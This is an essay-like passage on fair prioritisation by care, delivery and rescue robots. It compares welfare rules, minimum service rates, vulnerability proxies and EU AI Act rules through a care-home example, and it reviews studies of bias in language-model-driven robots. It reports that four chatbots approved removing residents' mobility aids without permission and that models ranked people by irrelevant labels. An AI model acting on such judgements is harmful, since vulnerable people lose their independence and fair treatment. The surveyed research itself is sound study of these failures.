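Tonight Mrs Vega is both the more vulnerable resident and the worse off, so her case doesn't show how the rules differ. Prioritarianism and maximin depend on how a person is doing, while a vulnerability weight depends on what could happen to them and how little they could do about it. On another evening Mrs Vega might be as frail as ever but cheerful and comfortable at 6, while Mr Holt is in severe pain at 2, and a visit might raise either of them by 3. The vulnerability weight would still send the robot to Mrs Vega, by 4.5 to 3, but the square root would send it to Mr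 Holt, by 0.822 to 0.551, and so would maximin.

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) sets out two conditions that economists use for measures of social welfare. *Symmetry* requires that the total stay the same if two people swap levels of wellbeing. The *Pigou-Dalton principle* requires that moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one always count as an improvement, provided the amount is less than half the gap between them. Square-root prioritarianism meets both conditions, but the vulnerability weight meets neither. On the evening when Mr Holt is in severe pain, taking one unit from him and giving it to Mrs Vega would even count as an improvement under the weight. A defender of the weight can answer that it attaches to frailty, not to Mrs Vega in particular, so it would pass to Mr Holt if he became frail. This answers the charge of favouritism, but the weight would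 still allow the robot to take from someone in pain to benefit someone who is comfortable.

Brandão and colleagues conflate being at risk with being badly off in their account of disaster response, where an accepted principle is to reach the people most at risk first. They connect this principle with prioritarianism and give as examples people in poor health and people in houses that may collapse. But a healthy person in such a house is doing well until it collapses, so a drone that ranked people by their present wellbeing would pass them over.

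A prioritarian robot gives extra weight to such dangers only if it applies the function to each possible outcome before averaging. Suppose Mrs Vega is comfortable at 7 but has a one in five chance of a fall that would take her to 1, and a visit would prevent it. The visit is worth 1.2 to her on average. Mr Holt, at 6, would gain 1.2 for certain, so the two calls tie on total benefit. If the robot takes the square root of each possible outcome and then averages, Mrs Vega's visit is worth 0.2 × (√7 − √1) = 0.329 and Mr Holt's is worth √7.2 − √6 = 0.234. If it averages first and then takes the square root, the figures are 0.237 and 0.234, and she has almost no priority over him.

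If the robot takes the square root first, any vulnerability weight it then applies needs a reason other than the danger of a fall, such as the calls Mrs Vega doesn't make.

### How strong the priority should be

The square root is one curve among many. *Eigenism* (2026), a proposal for an ethics that covers both humans and AI, adopts a family of curves from welfare economics in which a single number, p, sets the strength of the priority. In its usual form the function is

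g(u) = u¹⁻ᵖ ÷ (1 − p), or the logarithm of u when p = 1

At p = 0 this is plain addition. At p = 0.5 it ranks actions exactly as the square root does, and as p grows the results approach maximin. With the original numbers, the robot goes to Mrs Vega if p is above about 0.34. If Mr Holt would gain 5, p must be above about 0.56 for the robot to go to her. With the logarithm, he would have to gain more than 9 for his call to come first.

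A moderate curve gives less protection than it seems to. In the triage example of *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), a planner has one ventilator and two patients, and the ventilator multiplies the utility of whoever receives it by the same factor. If the patients start at 2 and 6 and the ventilator would double either figure, maximizing total benefit gives it to the patient at 6, who gains more. Using the square root gives the same result. The logarithm produces a tie, and only a steeper curve or maximin gives the ventilator to the patient at 2. A care home that chose the square root to protect its weakest residents might find the robot spending its time with those who respond best to help.

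The curve expresses a moral judgement that the same improvement in wellbeing matters more for somebody who is badly off. *Eigenism* applies it after measuring wellbeing, and that measure already accounts for the fact that a second bottle of water is worth less than the first.

Some of these formulas have problems when wellbeing is very low. The square root and the logarithm are undefined for wellbeing below zero, which a resident in agony might well have, so *Eigenism* extends its function with a branch that drops steeply as suffering deepens. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* observes that under maximin, one person with a welfare of 0 keeps the minimum at 0 whatever happens to everyone else. If a third resident were dying upstairs and the robot could do nothing for her, maximin would rate visiting Mrs Vega, visiting Mr Holt and spending the night on the charging station as equally good.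 The usual repair, *leximin*, breaks such ties by comparing the welfare of the next worst-off person, and then the next.

### The same weight every evening

Suppose the two calls clash every evening with the original numbers. Over four weeks, the weight of 1.5 sends the robot to Mrs Vega on all 28 evenings, and Mr Holt never gets his water. A nurse could defend any one of those decisions, but hardly all 28 together. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, observe that research on algorithmic fairness has mostly dealt with isolated decisions, whereas a robot makes decisions in sequence and each can affect the next.

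Prioritarianism partly corrects for neglect, provided the robot keeps its figures up to date. If each evening without help lowers Mr Holt by one point, a visit to him is worth 0.713 on the first evening, 0.764 on the second and 0.828 on the third, when it exceeds the 0.822 for a visit to Mrs Vega. Maximin sends the robot to him only on the sixth evening, once he has sunk below her. The fixed weight never sends it to him, because his gain is still 4 and hers still counts as 4.5.

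A minimum service rate of one quarter would give Mr Holt 7 of the 28 evenings under any of these rules. Brandão and colleagues describe a related rule for hospitals, where a robot would make M times as many visits to first-priority patients as to second-priority patients. If M were 3, Mrs Vega would get three visits for each of Mr Holt's, so he would again get a quarter of the visits.

Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, set a minimum rate at which a learning robot must give resources to each teammate. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and has to find the best one while losing as little as possible on the others. The paper treats each teammate as a slot machine, and the payout is how well that person uses what the robot hands over.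 A standard algorithm scores each person by their average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks with each turn they get, then picks the person with the highest score. Over time, it hardly ever returns to the weaker performers.

Their remedy is to reserve turns for each person. For a minimum rate of one quarter and two people, the algorithm divides time into blocks of four turns, reserves one for each person and awards the other two by score. After t turns, nobody's share can be lower than the guaranteed rate minus 1/t. A second version draws lots and meets the rate only on average. Claure and colleagues also prove that the algorithm learns almost as efficiently as it would without the constraint. But their proof compares it with an ideal player who has to respect the same reserved turns, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by reserving them.

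They paired 282 online participants in a cooperative version of Tetris to see how people would react. Over 30 turns, the algorithm decided who controlled the next seven pieces, with each player guaranteed a share of 25%, 33% or 50%. Weaker players guaranteed 33% trusted the system more than those guaranteed 25% (p = 0.037). Trust was also higher at 50% than at 25%, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The researchers had expected teams to score worse when weak players got more turns, but found no significant difference, and the median score was higher with the larger guarantees. Weak players did worse per turn when they had few turns, perhaps because they stopped trying.

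The experiment took place on screens, without a robot, and concerned skill rather than need. The minimum rate protects whoever the main rule neglects. If a care robot learned from the number of tasks it completed per hour, it would gradually give less time to Mrs Vega, who is slow, and the minimum rate would protect her rather than Mr Holt.

Reserved turns are assigned regardless of what is at stake at the time, and this matters more in a care home than in Tetris. Mr Holt's turn could fall on the evening when Mrs Vega is already on her feet without her frame. A sensible home would count his share over a week, let an emergency interrupt his turn and give him the missed visit later. This is no longer a bandit problem, because in a bandit problem one choice has no effect on the situation at the next. Nashed and colleagues report that fairness guarantees for bandits remain hard to extend to problems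 where choices do affect later situations. Care homes face such problems, since a fall that left Mrs Vega in bed for a month would alter every later decision.

### How fair the robot seems

Mr Holt has already waited once this evening, which may affect how he judges the next delay. Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, studied how such judgements change during an interaction with a robot. Forty participants each played three two-minute games of Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a small humanoid, Nao, shot down enemies for one side or the other. In the first game, Nao divided its help equally. In the other two, it helped only one side for a minute, either at the start or at the end, and divided its help equally for the rest. The favoured side was Shutter for half the participants and the participant for the other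 half. Afterwards, participants watched a recording of each game, which stopped at three points so that they could rate Nao's fairness from 1 to 5.

When the favouritism came early, the average rating fell from 2.88 to 1.92 by the middle of the game. After a minute of equal help, it had risen only to 2.22, which was not a significant recovery. When the favouritism came late, the rating fell from 3.28 in the middle to 1.82 at the end. When participants rated whole games afterwards, they gave the equal one 3.48 and the two unequal ones 1.60 and 1.63, so the timing of the favouritism made no difference to the overall rating. If people in care homes react similarly, serving Mr Holt promptly for the rest of the night may not make up for the earlier wait. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the game lasted two minutes and residents would live with a robot for months.

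Participants whom Nao favoured rated it somewhat fairer than those it neglected did (2.45 against 1.96), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Of the explanations from people who had watched Nao favour Shutter, 23.4% mentioned bias, compared with 10.9% from people who had received the extra help themselves. Among the neglected participants, judging Nao unfair correlated more strongly with a sense that it had behaved inappropriately (0.80) than with a feeling that it had hurt their chances (0.62). This gives the home some reason to tell Mr Holt why he is waiting, although the study didn't test whether an explanation helps.

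None of these players needed help more than their opponent did, so equal shares were the natural standard. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) used other standards, with separate questionnaire items on whether a robot was fair in giving people the tasks they were best at and in giving them the tasks they preferred. There is little evidence on need as a standard. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), one care home resident thought it fair to the others if the robot went to people who needed help instead of waiting for a therapy session to end. That is close to the judgement a vulnerability weight relies on, but it comes from only one person, who was not the one left waiting in pain.

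### Spare robots and rescue drones

*Fair Robust Assignment using Redundancy* (Malencia, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) covers how to assign a few spare robots to deliveries of emergency supplies when travel times are uncertain. Each delivery already has one robot on the way. Sending a second shortens the expected wait, because whichever arrives first completes the job. A utilitarian planner sends the spares where they save the most time in total. Malencia and colleagues instead minimise the longest expected wait, which is maximin applied to delays.

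When the goal is to minimize the longest wait, a planner that adds one robot at a time can easily choose badly, because the longest wait doesn't fall unless the new robot happens to help the person waiting longest. The paper's algorithm therefore starts with a trial limit on the wait and calculates how many spare robots would bring everyone under it. If there are enough robots, it repeats the calculation with a stricter limit, and otherwise with a looser one. In 500 simulated transport networks, each with 16 deliveries and four spare robots, the algorithm concentrated on the longest waits. The utilitarian planner reduced the average wait by more, but in over half of the simulations it did not help the person who was worst off.

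The formula counts only minutes of waiting, so a man waiting for a blanket counts as much as a woman waiting for insulin. In the care home, a second robot would go to the room at the far end of the corridor, regardless of who lived there. Multiplying each wait by a vulnerability weight would fix that, but it would again raise the question of how large the weight should be.

Brandão and colleagues used census data to simulate a rescue drone over Oxford. The drone started from the centre and had a limited range. When it thoroughly searched the area around its base, more than half the people it found were aged 20 to 24, because so many students live there. That age group makes up about 15% of the city. Older people, whom disaster workers might want to reach first, live further out. The researchers then looked for routes on which the ages of the people found would match those of the whole city.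 On these routes, the share aged 20 to 24 fell to between 17% and 22%.

Matching the ages more closely meant finding fewer people, and no route matched them perfectly. But the route that found the most people, around 33,000, found slightly more than the simple search and was much less skewed towards the young. Some of the unfairness had therefore come from a poorly planned route and could be removed without finding fewer people. A care home might likewise find that a better patrol route, or a charging station nearer to Mrs Vega's room, helped her as much as giving her extra weight in the formula.

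Standard route planners score each place separately and add up the scores, but whether a route is fair depends on everyone along it. In the simulation, scoring fairness place by place produced a result about twice as far from the target. A corridor robot has the same problem if it tries to make each visit fair instead of the whole night.

### The levelling-down objection

Some rules aim at equality itself. Brandão and colleagues give a formula for two people that subtracts a penalty for the gap between them:

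u₁ + u₂ − α|u₁ − u₂|

With the original numbers, any α above one seventh sends the robot to Mrs Vega. But suppose the robot has helped her, so that she is at 5 and Mr Holt is at 6. If α is greater than 1, the formula gives a better score if Mr Holt drops to 5 and nobody gains anything, because the two are then equal. The philosopher Derek Parfit made the *levelling-down objection* to such results famous. According to this objection, making one person worse off is not an improvement in any respect when it benefits no one.

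In the Oxford simulation, requiring the planner to find equal numbers of men and women left both groups worse off, because it found fewer of each than when it aimed for the city's actual proportions.

Egalitarians can reply that equality is one value among several and should not be pursued at the expense of all the others. The formula allows for this when α is below 1, because a loss that benefits no one then always lowers the score. Prioritarianism avoids the objection altogether, since it attaches no value to the gap between people and any gain to anyone raises the sum. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a paper on choosing whom to enlist to spread information fairly through a network, connects the objection with *monotonicity*, the condition that an outcome better for some people and worse for none must rank higher. Maximin fails this condition in a mild way. It would not recommend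 taking the point from Mr Holt, but it ranks the two outcomes equally because the minimum is 5 in both.

A minimum service rate can level down too, if the designers write it as a share. Suppose the home guarantees Mr Holt a quarter of all visits and he wants only two a week. The robot can then make no more than eight visits a week without breaking the rule, and Mrs Vega loses any further visits for nobody's benefit. The designers can avoid this by guaranteeing Mr Holt two visits a week, or a share of the visits the robot offers, which he can decline.

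### Where the numbers come from

The weight of 1.5 does not follow from anything in philosophy or medicine. With the original numbers, the robot goes to Mrs Vega if the weight is above 1.33 and to Mr Holt if it is lower, so the designer seems to decide the case by choosing the weight. The same objection applies to choosing the square root over another curve.

A weight of 1 is also a choice. Maximizing total benefit gives Mrs Vega the same weight as Mr Holt, and that weight needs as much justification as any other. Getting rid of the formula doesn't help. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (2026) gave language models profiles of two people and maps of the routes to their homes, and asked which of them a delivery robot should serve first. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both released in 2024, tended to put the person with the lower rate of complaints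 first, while OpenAI's o1 tended to do the reverse. If a care home relied on such a model, Mr Holt, who calls often, might move up or down the list because the home had changed its software, and no one would have chosen the priority or be able to look it up.

Judgements about cases can also narrow the range. If experienced nurses agree that Mrs Vega should come first when Mr Holt would gain 4, but that he should come first when he would gain 5, the weight must lie between 1.33 and 1.67. More cases would narrow it further, or show that no single weight fits what the nurses believe. Brandão and colleagues recommend something similar for drones. They plot the fairest available route for each number of people found, so that the people responsible can see how many fewer people a fairer route would find before they choose one.

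In *Designing for Disagreement*, Ng (2026) assumes that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about who should come first. She proposes that an institution approve a short menu of priority modes, such as urgency first, queue order or extra consideration for vulnerable people. Authorised staff pick one for a shift. When the robot makes someone wait, it tells them which mode is in force. They can ask for an explanation or call a member of staff, but they cannot change the mode on the spot. At the care home, the robot would tell Mr Holt that urgent needs come first tonight and that it will come to him next.

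Ng's proposal makes the choice of 1.5 public and gives someone responsibility for it, which answers the worry about a programmer deciding in private, though it doesn't make 1.5 the right number. Ng has not tested the proposal, and she acknowledges that some groups may find it harder to lodge a challenge. Mrs Vega, for example, probably wouldn't complain if the home chose queue order, even though she would have the most to lose.

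### Comparing one person's wellbeing with another's

All four rules assume that Mrs Vega's 2 and Mr Holt's 6 are points on the same scale, but nobody can check this by comparing their experiences directly. The same problem arises even in work on delivery robots, where Malencia and colleagues allow each task its own measure of cost but warn that comparisons are meaningful only if the measures have similar scales. Waiting times are easy to compare in minutes, but waiting ten minutes on a cold floor is a very different experience from waiting ten minutes in an armchair.

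Total benefit and the vulnerability weight compare only gains, maximin compares levels, and prioritarianism compares both. Suppose Mrs Vega, who hates to bother people, makes everything sound 5 points better than it is, so the robot records her at 7, rising to 10 with a visit. Her gain is still 3, so the vulnerability weight still sends the robot to her. Under the prioritarian square root, a visit to her is now worth only 0.517, so the robot goes to Mr Holt. Maximin also sends it to him, because he now appears to be worse off. If Mr Holt instead exaggerates what the painkiller would do for him, claiming a gain of 5 when it is really 4, the vulnerability weight and the square root switch to him, while maximin still sends the robot to Mrs Vega. Both kinds of misreport can therefore change the prioritarian choice.

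One reply is that people make these comparisons all the time, as a night nurse must when deciding whom to see first. A robot could also apply one outside measure to everybody instead of relying on what residents say. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) lists some candidates, including the quantity of resources a person receives and quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. Such measures make the arithmetic possible by treating a unit as worth the same to everyone. That may be a fair enough public standard, even if a unit is really worth more to one person than to another. But these measures are too coarse for decisions as small as who gets a bottle of water.

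Another reply is to rely less on wellbeing. A minimum service rate requires only a count of visits. If the home guarantees visits to rooms, it does not even need a record of who has which condition. Brandão (2020), in a shorter paper also titled *Fair navigation planning*, suggests fairness between places as a fallback for disasters when data about the people are hard to get. A home could promise every room a visit each evening without knowing whether Mr Holt's pain is worse than Mrs Vega's fear of falling, though somebody would still have to decide whether one visit is enough.

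## How a robot judges who is vulnerable

A vulnerability weight requires information about the residents, unlike a promise of one visit per room. Before the robot can multiply Mrs Vega's gain by 1.5, it needs some reason to classify her as frail and Mr Holt as not frail. It might use the home's records, what residents declare, sensor data, or a guess based on how somebody looks and talks.

### Records, declarations, sensors and guesses

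The home's files hold Mrs Vega's diagnosis, medication and previous falls. They are good evidence of what changes slowly, such as weak legs or a failing memory, but poor evidence of her *status*, meaning the conditions that are true of her right now, because nobody updates a file when a walking frame rolls out of reach. Files also lack whatever the staff didn't see. If Mrs Vega slips in the bathroom, gets up and tells no one, her file won't show the fall, while Mr Holt's file grows because he reports every twinge. A program that counted entries would wrongly judge him to be frailer than her.

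Residents can supply some of the missing details themselves. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes the risks of a robot collecting personal information in conversation. Language software handles some dialects badly, so the robot may store something the person never said. People may not realise what the robot will do with their answers. Those who do realise may give false answers, either to avoid the behaviour they expect or to stop the robot from telling others. Mrs Vega doesn't want the staff to come every time she gets up, so if the robot asks whether she feels steady, she will probably say yes. Once Mr Holt learns that feeling unwell moves a call up the list, he has a reason to say he feels unwell even when he doesn't.

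The robot could also ask other people or overhear them. Azeem and colleagues warn that it would then adopt their mistakes and social biases. If a caregiver remarks that Mrs Vega "always manages", the robot might give her lower priority for weeks.

A sensor doesn't depend on people being candid, but it measures very little. The bed sensors that most Japanese residential homes use every day can detect movement on a mattress, but not where the walking frame is. A camera could, if its software recognises the person in the picture. Azeem and colleagues cite audits in which the person detectors used in social robots were more likely to miss children, women and people with darker skin. A fall alarm that relies on such a detector would protect these people less well, and the home might not notice, because a missed fall triggers no alert.

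The call button is a sensor too, and like the queue, it favours residents who readily ask for help. Suppose that in one week Mrs Vega needs help ten times and calls twice, while Mr Holt needs help six times and calls each time. In the call log, he appears to need help three times as often as she does. More weeks of data will not correct this, because the log doesn't record the times she needs help but doesn't call.

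The home could instead ask staff to check on everybody at set times for a week and write down each need they find. If Mrs Vega turned out to call about only one in five of her needs, the robot could multiply her calls by five when it estimates how much help she needs. But a resident who never calls would still have an estimate of zero, so only unrequested visits can reach that resident.

A robot can use appearance or speech to guess who is vulnerable, without needing a file or anyone's cooperation. Azeem and colleagues object that a camera cannot observe gender, race, nationality, religion or age, and that errors about one of these lead to errors about others. For example, a program that guesses nationality may take a British person for a Nigerian because she is Black. Frailty is a little different, since an unsteady walk is evidence of a risk of falling. But Mr Holt's pain might not show,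 and a resident whose speech is slurred after a stroke could sound confused when she isn't.

### How a small error changes who comes first

With the original numbers, the weight of 1.5 puts Mrs Vega ahead by only 4.5 to 4. The table shows how different mistakes would affect the choice.

| What the robot gets wrong | Value of helping Mrs Vega | Value of helping Mr Holt | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
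| Nothing | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | 1 × 4 = 4 | Mrs Vega |
| It uses an old file and gives her a weight of 1.3 | 1.3 × 3 = 3.9 | 4 | Mr Holt |
| She plays down her need, so it puts her gain at 2.6 | 1.5 × 2.6 = 3.9 | 4 | Mr Holt |
| It misses her frailty altogether | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | Mr Holt |
| It takes his stiff walk for frailty and gives him a weight of 1.2 | 4.5 | 1.2 × 4 = 4.8 | Mr Holt |

If the robot underestimates Mrs Vega's weight or her gain by just over a ninth, it will visit Mr Holt first instead. Overrating her frailty makes no difference this evening, but it could if Mr Holt stood to gain 5. He should then come first, by 5 to 4.5, but a robot that gave Mrs Vega a weight of 1.7 instead of 1.5 would score her visit at 5.1 and go to her.

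A robot will seldom be certain either way, so it has to compare two possible mistakes. A *missed need* means that Mrs Vega is frail and the robot goes to Mr Holt. By the home's own formula, this costs 4.5 − 4 = 0.5. A *false alarm* means that she is not frail, so that her proper weight is 1, and the robot goes to her anyway. This costs 4 − 3 = 1. If M is the cost of a missed need, F the cost of a false alarm and q the probability that she is frail, the robot should go to her when qM is greater than (1 − q)F, which is the same as

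q > F ÷ (F + M)

Here the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 1.5, or two thirds. If the robot is only 60% sure that Mrs Vega is frail, it should go to Mr Holt, even though she is more likely to be frail than not.

The false alarm does more harm than the missed need, even though the missed need could end in a broken hip, because Mr Holt is certainly in pain, while Mrs Vega's gain of 3 is an average over a few disastrous falls and many uneventful walks. If nobody else has called and the bed sensor suggests that she is getting up, a false alarm causes only a slight disturbance, say 0.2, while a missed need causes the full 4.5 of harm. The robot should then go if the probability that she needs help is above 0.2 ÷ 4.7, or about 4%. A home that set one fixed level of certainty for both situations would make the robot too cautious when it is idle or too quick to leave Mr Holt.

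False alarms also add up. Suppose the sensor registers 1,000 movements in a month, and 20 are attempts to get out of bed. It detects 18 of those 20, but it also raises the alarm for one in ten of the other 980. The caregiver receives 116 alerts, and fewer than one in six is real. Each wasted trip takes little time, but a caregiver who has climbed the stairs five times for nothing may respond slowly to the sixth alert, so false alarms can lead her to miss a real need. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright in which robots meant to reduce the workload in elder care increased it. If the robot went to look before alerting the caregiver, it would spare her most of those trips, though Mrs Vega might wake to find a machine at her door.

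### Why "elderly" is a poor proxy

A proxy is something easy to find out that stands in for something harder to find out. A programmer who used age as a proxy for vulnerability might give every elderly person the weight of 1.5. In a care home this would make almost no difference. Mrs Vega and Mr Holt would both qualify, so their visits would be worth 4.5 and 6, and the robot would go to Mr Holt, as it would without weights.

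A narrower age band would at least separate some residents from others, but it would still misjudge some of them. In a hypothetical home with 60 residents, 20 are over 85. Twelve of those 20 (60%) are prone to falls, as are 12 of the 40 younger residents (30%), so the older group is twice as likely to be at risk. But a rule that favours everyone over 85 gives extra weight to eight people who are steady on their feet and withholds it from 12 who are prone to falls, half of all the residents at risk.

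A resident's layers of vulnerability can change within a day, so the robot would do better to check the things it would otherwise infer from age, such as whether she can get up without help and where her walking frame is. Age may be the best evidence available when no such information exists, as for a rescue drone that has only census data, but a robot that passes the residents' doors every evening can get better evidence.

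"Disabled" is just as vague. Azeem and colleagues point out that some disabled people sometimes need more of a robot's time than others do, and sometimes less. A robot could reasonably avoid asking certain blind people to find an object in a room, but blindness varies in degree and is irrelevant to most other tasks. A robot given only such a label has to infer what the person can and cannot do. If it uses a language model for this, the model will draw on whatever its training text associated with the word.

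### Language models that choose whom to assist

Azeem and colleagues tested what happens when a robot relies on a language model for such decisions. They used a version of GPT-3.5 called text-davinci-003, which was common in robotics research at the time, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. They followed SayCan, an established method for connecting language models to robots. The program gives the model an unfinished description of the situation and a fixed list of possible endings. The model calculates p(l | i), the probability of each ending l given the description i, and the robot acts on the most probable ending. The full SayCan method also accounts for how likely the robot is to succeed at each action, but the researchers assumed that it could do all of them equally well.

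Two of their tasks concern whom to assist first. In one, a robot carrying luggage in a hotel sees two people in the lobby. In the other, a museum robot that tells people interesting facts has to decide whom to approach. Both descriptions identify each person only by a label, such as "a blind person" or "an older adult", and end just before the robot names its choice. Because a model may be biased toward whoever comes first in the sentence, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

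The table shows how far one kind of person led the other on average. A lead of 1 means the model was certain to choose the person named in the column heading, 0 means no preference, and a negative number means it preferred the other person.

| Model and task | Disabled person's lead over a nondisabled person | Lead of "an adult" over people with other age labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, hotel | 0.97 | 1.00 |
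| GPT-3.5, museum | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| Mistral 7B, hotel | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B, museum | −0.24 | 0.05 |

In the hotel task, GPT-3.5 almost always put the disabled person first, but it also put "an adult" ahead of every other age label, including "child", "older adult" and "elderly". No sensible view of who needs help with a suitcase would produce both results. A care home that tried GPT-3.5 on this task alone might have concluded that it neglects old people if the test left out the disability label, or that it looks after those who need help if the test included it. Mistral 7B was inconsistent between settings, leaning towards disabled people in the hotel and away from them in the museum.

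The wording of a label also mattered. In the hotel, GPT-3.5 preferred a white guest to one described as "Gypsy" or "African American", but it preferred a guest described as "Romani" or "Black" to a white one. The researchers suspect that the model picked up the associations of each word, including the use of "Gypsy" as a slur. Age labels had a similar effect in another task, choosing the robot's facial expression. Mistral 7B chose sadness for an "old" or "elderly" person but happiness or surprise for an "older adult". If a home used its files as input to such a model, Mrs Vega's treatment could depend on which word the nurse who admitted her used.

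In another task, a rescue robot had to rate people's priority as low, medium or high. GPT-3.5 rarely chose "low", but did so with a probability of at least 0.7 for people labelled white, able-bodied or "normal", among others. Mistral 7B chose it more often, again mostly for socially dominant groups, but also for Indian, Kenyan and Buddhist people. Azeem and colleagues regard these results as mostly positive, because disasters do put disabled people and several minorities at greater risk. They add that rating someone "low" when "medium" was available may show a lack of respect. The task also gave the models no information about the disaster, so their ratings would have been the same even if the able-bodied person had been under the rubble and the wheelchair user safely outside.

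The researchers warn that the hotel and museum tasks both imply that some people deserve help more than others, which they call problematic unless the robot has appropriate context, such as a person's disability support needs. On this view, GPT-3.5's preference for disabled guests is not acceptable merely because it favours a disadvantaged group. Needing help with a suitcase is a reason to go first, but a deaf guest may not need that help. When the same model chose whom to ask for help with a heavy box or with cooking dinner, it strongly preferred people without disabilities, whether or not the disability affected the task. A care robot with these preferences might bring Mrs Vega her tea before anyone else but avoid asking her to help lay the table, even if she could.

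Azeem and colleagues ran a separate safety test that is directly relevant to Mrs Vega's walking frame. They described 31 harmful tasks to four chatbots available in December 2023 (Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and HuggingChat running Llama 2) and asked them to rate whether each task was acceptable for a robot. The only harmful task that all four approved was taking away people's mobility aids without permission by moving the aids into a corner, perhaps because the instruction resembled tidying up. Each chatbot answered only once, so the test shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

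None of this involved a real robot or resident. The models are also old, and OpenAI has since closed the access to GPT-3.5 that the researchers used, so nobody can repeat that half of the discrimination test. The results don't show how a current model would treat Mrs Vega. But a single test could have made GPT-3.5 look either considerate or prejudiced, so a care home should try several wordings and tasks before it trusts a model.

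A newer study, *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, used vision-language models, which process images as well as text. A simulated robot had to deliver a confidential document about maternity, holiday or sick leave to one of two personnel staff members whose offices were equally far away: Tom, 25 and Asian, or Mary, 55 and American. Over 100 runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently sent the document to Mary, so she got all the work. The researchers suggest that her age, gender and background made her seem more experienced. Because the profiles differed in all three, the experiment cannot show which one mattered.

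The same paper includes the delivery test in which the models knew how often each recipient complained. Its text and the caption to its results contradict each other about which models served the frequent complainer first. In both, every model consistently favoured one of the two recipients, though complaints were irrelevant to the delivery. This is a reason not to give such a model Mr Holt's call history.

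### Hiding personal attributes

An obvious remedy is to keep personal details from the model. *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* does this with a filter that sometimes replaces an attribute with a false one. For example, it might pass on the right name with 70% probability and the other person's name with 30% probability. This is a form of *differential privacy*, a mathematical guarantee that an output reveals little about any one person's data. A number called ε measures how much it can reveal. For an attribute with two possible values, ε is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85.

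The paper measures unfairness by comparing the average burden or benefit that the robot's decisions bring to people who differ only in their sensitive attributes. The measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups in the same situation, so 0 means equal treatment. The researchers prove that it can never exceed ε if the burden depends only on what the robot decides. With the 70% filter, this means one group's average burden is at most about 2.3 times another's (0.7 ÷ 0.3). In their simulations, the robot shared the work more evenly as the filter added more noise.

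The proof assumes that the sensitive attributes are statistically independent of all the robot's other data. This is a strong assumption in a care home, where age is correlated with frailty, medication and the use of a walking frame. The researchers call it mild and suggest that a designer can first remove any overlap from the other data. But removing everything connected with age would also remove most of the information the robot needs about a fall.

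Suppose the filter covers the entry that records whether a resident is frail, and being frail earns a weight of 1.5. The filter passes on Mrs Vega's entry and Mr Holt's independently, each correctly with probability p. The robot goes to Mrs Vega first only when both entries are correct. If hers is wrong, she loses the 1.5 weighting, and if his is wrong, he gains it and wins by at least 6 to 4.5. Her chance of coming first is therefore p × p.

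| What the robot receives | How often Mrs Vega comes first |
|---|---|
| The true entries | 100% |
| Each entry correct with probability 90% | 81% |
| Each entry correct with probability 70% | 49% |
| Each entry decided by a coin toss | 25% |
| No entries at all | 0% |

The filter prevents the robot from discriminating against frail people and from giving them priority, because both require information about who is frail. The researchers acknowledge that too much privacy can make decisions worse when a task requires information about groups, and give clinical matters as an example. They also found that adding noise to the details of the task, such as the type of document, did not reliably make the robot fairer and could make it less fair.

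Azeem and colleagues reject identical treatment as the solution. They point out that giving a toddler and an adult the same amount of food would be unfair to the adult, who needs more. Personal characteristics matter to many of a robot's tasks, but how they matter depends on the task. The researchers suggest abandoning the goal of a robot that takes any instruction in any setting, and instead approving each robot only for particular conditions in which it has been tested.

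In the care home, the part of the robot that ranks the calls might receive "cannot stand without support" and "frame out of reach" but no name, age, nationality or complaint history. Both facts correlate with age, so older residents would still come first more often than younger ones. That is easier to defend than a rule about age, because a resident of 70 who cannot stand gets the same weight as one of 90. The home would also have to watch what people say to the robot. Azeem and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to take the order of "the Chinese customer", which puts nationality back into the model's input. A caregiver who told the robot to see to "the old lady in room twelve" would reveal her age in the same way.

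### What the EU AI Act forbids

The EU's AI Act also uses the word "vulnerabilities", in Article 5(1)(b), and a reader might expect it to require priority for people like Mrs Vega. It does something else. In the wording that *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* reproduces, the provision bans the sale, introduction or use of an AI system that meets three conditions:

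- It exploits vulnerabilities that a person or group has because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation".
- Its objective or its effect is to distort the behaviour of that person, or of someone in that group, to a material degree.
- The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion robot that used Mrs Vega's poor memory to sell her the same costly service every week could well fall under the ban, if the harm were significant. The maker could not avoid the ban by showing that nobody intended this effect, because the effect is enough. The ban covers care homes as well as manufacturers, because the adopted text from the Council of the EU defines a "deployer" as any organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.

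The Act does not define vulnerabilities. The law firm Holla, in *The AI Act explained*, reads the term broadly, as any cognitive, emotional or physical weakness that makes it harder for a person to decide freely or resist influence. But it notes that the ban covers only weaknesses due to the three listed causes. Vulnerability here means vulnerability to manipulation. Mrs Vega's unsteady legs make her vulnerable in the sense that matters when the robot ranks calls, but they don't make her easier to deceive.

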